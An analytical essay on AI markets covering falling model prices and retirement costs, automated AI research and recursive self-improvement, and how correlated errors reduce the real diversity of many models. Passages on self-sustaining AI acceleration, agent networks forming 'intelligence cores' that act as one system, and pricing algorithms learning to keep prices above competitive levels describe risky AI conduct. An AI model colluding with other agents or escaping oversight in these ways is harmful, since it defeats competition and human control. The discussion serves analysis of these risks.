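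Prices have kept falling for people who don't need the latest abilities. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) records that OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Luna's output costs 50 cents per million tokens, while GPT-4's cost $30 in early 2024, so the price of roughly that level of ability has fallen by a factor of 60 in less than three years. This comparison relies on the seller's own recommendation rather than a careful test of equal quality, but the fall would still be very large under a much less favourable comparison.

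The picture is different when OpenAI withdraws a model. It gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, its smaller versions and o3 on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares their list prices with those of the recommended replacements. At those prices, a firm that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million in reply would pay the following amounts each month.

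| Old model | Monthly bill | Recommended replacement | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,250 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | $450 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1,500 |
| GPT-5 nano | $90 | GPT-6 Luna | $150 |
| o3 | $2,800 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |

Every recommended replacement costs more. The new models are more capable, so customers who can use the extra ability may be getting good value. A firm that was satisfied with GPT-5 mini has less reason to welcome a bill that more than triples. Switching to Luna instead would cut its bill from $450 to $150, but the firm would first have to check that Luna does the job well enough.

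The price of a fixed level of ability is falling while customers' bills are rising. Customers benefit from the falling price if they keep testing models and switching to the cheapest one that is good enough. Those who follow the supplier's recommendation may pay more each time, although the price list doesn't show whether the increase is a markup or the recommended models cost more to run.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a quarter of GPT-6.2 Sol's list price. But according to Handy AI, the default for interactive work is a faster version at $3 and $15, 50% more than Sol. Faster answers may well cost more to supply. The number of tokens per task also varies between models, so cost per task is better evidence of a saving than price per token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came second on cost per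 task in independent tests.

Firms that have fine-tuned a model are in a harder position, because when OpenAI shuts down a base model, every fine-tuned version of it stops working on the same day. GPT-5 lasted 16 months. In the earlier example, an adaptation paid for itself after about 220 million requests. If a base model lasts 16 months and the firm adapts it on release day, the firm needs about 14 million requests a month to break even, or 28 million if it starts eight months later. Short model lives therefore push firms with less traffic back to general models, even when a specialised one would be cheaper to run.

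A firm that adapts an open-weight model faces no date on which a provider will shut the model down. But if computers are scarce, the firm may pay much of what it saves on the model to whoever sells or rents out the computers.

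## Whether a specialist in AI research would produce all the others

A model specialised in AI research could make all the other specialists cheap to build. A developer could train a system to do only the tasks of AI research, such as coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. That system could then build specialists in law or medicine, as well as a better AI researcher that would produce the next specialists faster. If this worked, it would soon hardly matter whether the world had started with one model or a hundred. The firm that controlled the AI researcher could add a new field whenever it liked, and might lead in all of them.

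A specialist in AI research would produce all the others only if AI did most of AI research, each improvement sped up the next enough to sustain progress, and skill at research were enough to produce skill at everything else. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns AI research itself, and very little of it shows whether skill at research leads to skill at medicine or law.

### Research without a self-improving machine

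In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research, which is made up of human tasks. I. J. Good had written in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers usually imagined a single agent rewriting itself. Drexler saw no need for such an agent, because one stable system can build another without either changing itself. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything.

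Drexler could point to modest examples of automated AI research. By 2017, researchers had used reinforcement learning to discover better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the program searched through. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought that automating fairly narrow searches could speed up research a great deal, because much of the work is testing how slightly new ideas fit together.

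The "AI researcher" in his account is therefore a collection of services, and an intelligence explosion could happen in a world of many specialised models. He didn't claim that one firm would own them.

He also distinguished two kinds of work that people making this argument tend to conflate. He thought basic research on algorithms could proceed quickly with little human guidance, whereas developing an application needs a lot, since someone has to find out what its users want. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he suggested that the time needed to build and integrate a new specialist could shrink from months to hours "when performance metrics are good and risks are low". This condition is important because a developer can check within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but may wait years to learn whether a treatment plan worked.

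### Fields that an AI researcher can't practise

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) bases his case against the argument on this difficulty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't think a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He thinks models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material for them to practise most jobs.

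Programming is unusual because the internet contains millions of actual programs, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares learning those jobs from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write persuasively about the board game Dominion, but its training was poorly suited to teaching it to win. Better algorithms might let a model learn more from each example, but they don't help if there are no examples.

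An automated researcher could try to invent the missing practice. Reed replies that it couldn't know whether success in a simulation meant success in the world. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. He adds, following Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until customers act, so no simulation can reveal what people will pay for a product that nobody has offered them.

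Suppose, with invented figures, that building a specialist medical model takes three months of engineering and nine months of collecting results from real clinics. If automated research made the engineering a hundred times faster, the total would fall from twelve months to just over nine. If the engineering took nine months and the collecting three, the same speedup would cut the total to just over three months.

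However, a nine-month delay is not much of a barrier by itself, because a firm could collect results in a hundred fields at the same time. Access is a harder problem, because hospitals and law firms would have to use the models and agree to share the results. Reed himself writes that organisations with data have far more power than they realise. He also thinks AI companies might get around these organisations by entering industries one after another, or even by building factories to record people at work. His argument therefore supports the view that skill would spread more slowly and at greater expense, and that other firms would have some bargaining power. It doesn't show that the spread would stop, nor does he claim that.

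The best reply to Reed is that automated researchers might discover how to make a model that learns any job quickly once it starts work. He doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, and points out that evolution had such a set. But people can learn to deal with contracts and computer programs, which were not among evolution's problems. An algorithm that developers had tested only on unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics might likewise work on real jobs. Reed calls part of his case a guess, and the opposite guess seems about as plausible on this point.

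### Growth that waits for other things

Some sceptics think that growth would stay gradual even if AI could do all the thinking, because growth also requires energy, factories, scientific instruments and time to build them. They point out that the world economy's growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even as computers took over more of the calculation behind science and engineering. This is weak evidence about AI, since population growth also slowed and those computers couldn't replace the scientists. But it is a reason not to assume that automating more thinking will necessarily speed up growth.

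AI research has similar bottlenecks. Testing an idea takes chips, and new chips need buildings and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

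### How much of its own research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that to reach AL5, a system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

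凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's own models judged how much of the work they had done.

The rise from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much changed in six months. If a lot of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised all of it to AL4 at once. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, the remaining work may even slow research down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as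 Claude wrote more of the code, Anthropic's progress came to depend on how fast people could review it.

OpenAI similarly announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. There is less evidence that AI systems can choose which tasks to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

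#### Estimates of speed

Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely, and people are poor judges of this. Technical workers in one survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's researchers put the figure at about 4. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its size and wording. METR added that Anthropic's reasoning had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research.

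METR later studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers.

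Anthropic judged that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace. Both findings could be right. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But METR's range is too wide to say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which Reed expects to improve fastest.

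These are the best figures available, but they come largely from companies that choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure the automation of AI research or forecast where it is heading.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee explosive progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its successor entirely on its own, while others use the phrase for any feedback at all. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers, the amount of computing or other outside inputs. If the difficulty of finding good ideas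 rises fast enough, progress will slow even when machines do all the research.

Their test multiplies three numbers:

*r* × *s* × *e* > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Their best estimate is 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources that companies put into research have each roughly tripled every year. *s* is how much more research gets done when AI models improve, and *e* is how much models improve when algorithms do. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and past data give an *e* of about 6.5. To pass the test, *s* must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15% more productive.

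Nobody has measured *s* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's researchers were right that Claude had since made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and research also depends on computing power, which faster engineers don't supply. They conclude that the feedback was probably not strong enough to sustain itself, but was getting stronger.

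The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% makes it look, because 9% is an average over 16 points and the recent rate could be higher. If productivity grew from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, which passes the test.

The value of *r* matters just as much. The paper lists one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% is enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

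An acceleration could also stall soon after it began. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing to a hundredth would still leave 50.5% of the original total, so efficiency would not quite double, and further work on the same process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with tasks whose results take many, such as choosing a new network design.

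### From AI research to other industries

Self-sustaining progress in AI research could leave most industries much as they were. Cunningham and colleagues show this by separating narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for acceleration, so AI could get better at AI research ever faster while its usefulness to a hospital or a builder grew no faster than before. They think this is more likely in the near future than an acceleration in everything, and expect the fastest progress in software, mathematics and games. Their conclusion is close to Reed's, though they are more open to the possibility that a narrow system will discover an efficient way of learning on the job.

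The little direct evidence from other industries shows small effects so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms adopt new technology slowly, so the survey is better evidence of how they have used AI than of what an automated researcher could build for them.

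Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. But the users made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew more about the subject. Skill at coding is useful in many occupations, but these sessions don't show that Claude had acquired the other skills those occupations require. That fits Drexler's view that building specialists takes experts from outside the AI companies.

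#### Would one firm lead everywhere?

A self-sustaining acceleration could turn a small lead in AI research into a large one. Suppose one firm is three months ahead of another, and some measure of capability doubles every year. The leader is then about 19% ahead. If capability starts doubling every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as the other firm on that measure. Cunningham and colleagues warn of gaps like this between companies and between countries. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI is taking over parts of their research, so neither has such a system to itself.

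To lead in medicine or law, a firm would also need practice in those fields. If Reed is right about data, a leader with far better algorithms would still need hospitals to let it learn from their patients. It could afford to pay them more than its rivals could, but a hospital group that sold the same access to several AI companies would help keep the market competitive. If Reed is wrong, and automated researchers find a way for AI to learn any job from very little experience, the hospitals will have much less to sell.

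## Whether many models behave as independent systems

If several AI companies train medical models on hospital records, a patient can get a second opinion from another company's model. That opinion is of little use if both models make the same mistakes, which can happen when they come from the same base model or were trained on much the same data. Even very different models can be wrong at the same time if one orchestrator decides what information each one receives. Counting models can therefore overstate how much variety an economy has.

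Suppose three medical models each misread 10% of scans, and a hospital goes with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong whenever exactly two models are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8% of scans. If the three always err on the same scans, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the hospital has paid for three models to get the accuracy of one.

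Real models fall somewhere in between. Say that on 40% of scans the three behave like copies of one another, and on the rest they err independently. The majority is then wrong on 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2.8%, or about 5.7% of scans. In this example the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.4. Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of votes. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

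*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent models. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand models are worth no more than 2.5.

### Whether a second company's model errs differently

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most correct answers however different they are. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 open-weight models on another set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

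Models from different companies make only slightly more varied mistakes than models from the same company. After controlling for accuracy and other features, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points among the 71 models and 7 points among the open-weight ones. Accuracy had a larger effect. Among the 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. A hospital that buys from two companies therefore gains a little variety, but may lose more variety than that by choosing the two most accurate models.

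These results probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models, so even independent models would give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts. The questions that two accurate models both miss may also have unusually tempting wrong answers, because accurate models get the easy questions right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate these effects from real similarity between the models.

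In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even after a rough adjustment for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

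The same measure gave 5.8 effective votes for human annotators. The comparison may be biased in favour of people, because the test defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people chose.

Models are less independent when they share a base model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two judge models trained from the same base model by the same procedure, differing only in the random numbers that training started from. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel was worth only 0.11 of an independent vote.

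*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. The formula converts these correlations into effective votes as follows.

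| Source of the answers | Correlation of errors | Three answers | Nine answers | Thirty answers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | None |
| Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Different small models | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One small model, asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Kohli's models and the small models did different tasks, and the difference in tasks may explain the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.59. The last two rows are comparable. In them, thirty different small models are better than thirty copies of one, but the number makes the advantage look much larger than it is.

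*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models voting on software packages were worth 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure is less persuasive than it looks because the calculation treats all agreement as dependence, including agreement on the right answer, so five models that were always right would count as only one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and concluded that they function as a single oracle with noise. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently make random guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will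 still have a correlation of 0.86, because both are compared with the same outcomes. The figure of 0.77 is therefore very weak evidence that the three models behave alike.

### Similar answers when no answer is right

Much paid work has no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1. Across pairs of different models from a set of 25 leading ones, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases.

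In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores need a better standard of comparison. Two answers to the same request usually share a language, a topic and a rough length, so they typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Some of the effect remained after correcting for this, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

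In a new test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% of 750 metaphors about time used a river. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a good set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more adventurous instructions, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A firm can get some variety cheaply by changing its instructions, but probably less than by hiring several people.

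### A patchwork that acts as one system

Models can also stop being independent because they work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) proposes the "patchwork hypothesis", that general capability may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. An agent is a model with the tools and instructions to carry out tasks. Tomašev, Franklin and their co-authors all work at Google DeepMind. One of them is Seb Krier, who argued against the idea that a single genius model would do all the work.

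One example is a financial report written by a network of agents. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A writes up the results. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

Like Barnett, they expect many cheap agents because a leading model costs too much for most jobs. They add that even if leading models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. The software that guides an agent through one kind of work can also make it worse at other kinds, so agents may specialise even when they run on the same weights.

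Tomašev and colleagues also point to the uneven abilities of individual models, most of which couldn't complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. This argument has weakened since METR estimated in May 2026 that the tasks an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time would take a person at least 16 hours. The argument from cost doesn't depend on such limits.

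Even if specialised models are trained gradually, the share of tasks AI can do could rise suddenly, much as others expect it to with a general model. If connecting agents is expensive, the network will stay sparse, but common communication standards could make connection almost free and adoption very fast. A better orchestrator could also make an existing network generally capable all at once, by finding the right agent for each part of a job.

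Under the hypothesis, there would be many separate agents, but they may act as one system. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for "intelligence cores", stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information and keep working as a unit. They note that the agents may be copies of one base model, which would make coordination easier. A core could also include agents from many firms. The market would then look competitive when measured by market share, even if the agents made their important decisions together.

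An orchestrator can create common errors among models that have nothing else in common. In the financial example, if A asks for the wrong year's filings, C and D will work on the wrong year even if they make no errors themselves. Suppose the hospital's three independent models receive their patient summaries from one orchestrator, and a misleading summary makes all three wrong on 5% of scans. The majority is then wrong on 5% + 95% × 2.8%, or about 7.7% of scans, instead of 2.8%, which removes most of the benefit of having three models.

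Shared weaknesses hurt when models check one another's work, but they can help when a job needs every model to succeed. For example, a financial report prepared by four agents is right only if all four do their parts correctly. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole report is right 81% of the time. If they always fail on the same reports, it is right 95% of the time.

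Different roles don't guarantee different weaknesses. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models a population of agents that start without roles. When two agents meet, each can go ahead or give way, and their average payoff is highest when one goes ahead and the other gives way. Each agent gets a noisy signal, based on past behaviour, of how it compares with the other. If the signal is reliable enough and past behaviour counts for long enough, the agents settle into complementary roles, and their average payoff rises from 2.5 to as much as 4 per encounter. The platform's operator controls the signal, so it influences which roles appear. This is a theoretical result about very simple agents, but it illustrates how copies of one AI model could take on specialised roles and still share the same blind spots.

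### Competition, prices and common failures

Competition between similar models tends to lower prices, but a hospital that switches suppliers to avoid a particular kind of error may find the same error in the new model.

Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would reject the same people. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20% still got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

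When each firm could hire only one person, the results were less one-sided. People who found jobs got ones they liked better when firms shared a model, because the applicants the model favoured received several offers and could choose. Firms did worst with a shared model and best when each used one of the newest models. The newest models resembled one another more than a random selection did, but for the firms their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

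Similar errors also make quality harder to check. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI judges could decide whether an agent has fulfilled its contract, and so whether it gets paid. But Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own company. A supplier's model could therefore favour that supplier's specialist models when judging their work, even if nobody intended it.

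Prices could stay high even with many sellers. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price by observing the market, without communicating. Suppose two firms each sell a service to 500 customers for $3. The service costs $1 to supply, so each firm earns $1,000. If one firm cut its price to $2.50 and the other did nothing, the first would win all 1,000 customers and earn $1,500. If the other matched the cut at once, each would earn only $750, so a firm that expects an instant response will keep its price at $3. Using the same model to set both prices might make the response easier to predict, but the effect in the cited research doesn't depend on the algorithms being the same, so using different models wouldn't necessarily prevent high prices.

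Simultaneous failures matter most to whoever covers the losses. Suppose an insurer covers a hundred firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $10 million. The average cost is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, $40 million in reserve is enough in 99.7% of years. If all hundred firms use models with the same flaw and always fail together, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer owes $1 billion. An insurer that assumed the hundred models were independent would charge far too little for that risk.

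### What specialised data, tools and training change

Most of the experiments used general models, which answered the same questions from what they had learned in training. Specialised models would do many different jobs, and a model that drafts leases can't repeat the mistakes of one that reads scans. Competing models may be trained on data from different hospitals, with different patients and scanners. Their developers may also reward different behaviour after pre-training and connect the models to different tools. In the medical comparisons, OpenEvidence's largest advantage over general models was the quality of its sources, and products can differ in this way even if their underlying models are much alike.

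This reply is plausible, but the experiments hardly test it, because they don't measure how much variety a hundred thousand private scans would add. They do show that a different company name adds little variety, and that changing only the random numbers in training adds even less.

Giving a model tools may help more than consulting additional models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though no doubt sometimes by luck. Voting couldn't exploit these useful differences because the right answer was sometimes in the minority. A model that could look up the relevant law would have a better way to choose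 an answer than counting votes.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that developers should create such differences on purpose. It draws on mathematical work by Hong and Page, in which groups whose members use different methods search more possible solutions and can outperform groups of the best individuals. It also describes research on stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers gave up on the idea. A few kept working on it, and by 1984 they had strong evidence for it. If copies of one model had been doing all the research, they might all have stopped investigating bacteria in 1954.

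The argument gives a reason to value varied AI researchers, but no reason to expect that anyone will pay for the variety. A laboratory that backs an unpopular idea bears the whole loss if it is wrong, while everyone shares the benefit if it is right. In other cases the customer gets the benefit directly. Suppose a hospital has a model that misreads 10% of scans, and asks a doctor to check every scan on which a second model disagrees. If the second model makes exactly the same errors, 10% of scans are still misread. If the second model is worse, misreading 15% of scans, but its errors are independent of the first model's, both are wrong on only 1.5%. The doctor would have to check 22% of the scans, which many hospitals would accept.

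A seller with unusual data could therefore charge for its model's difference as well as its accuracy. The hospital would have to test both models on the same scans to know what it was paying for. Kim and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report how often models make the same mistakes, which could often be calculated from existing results.
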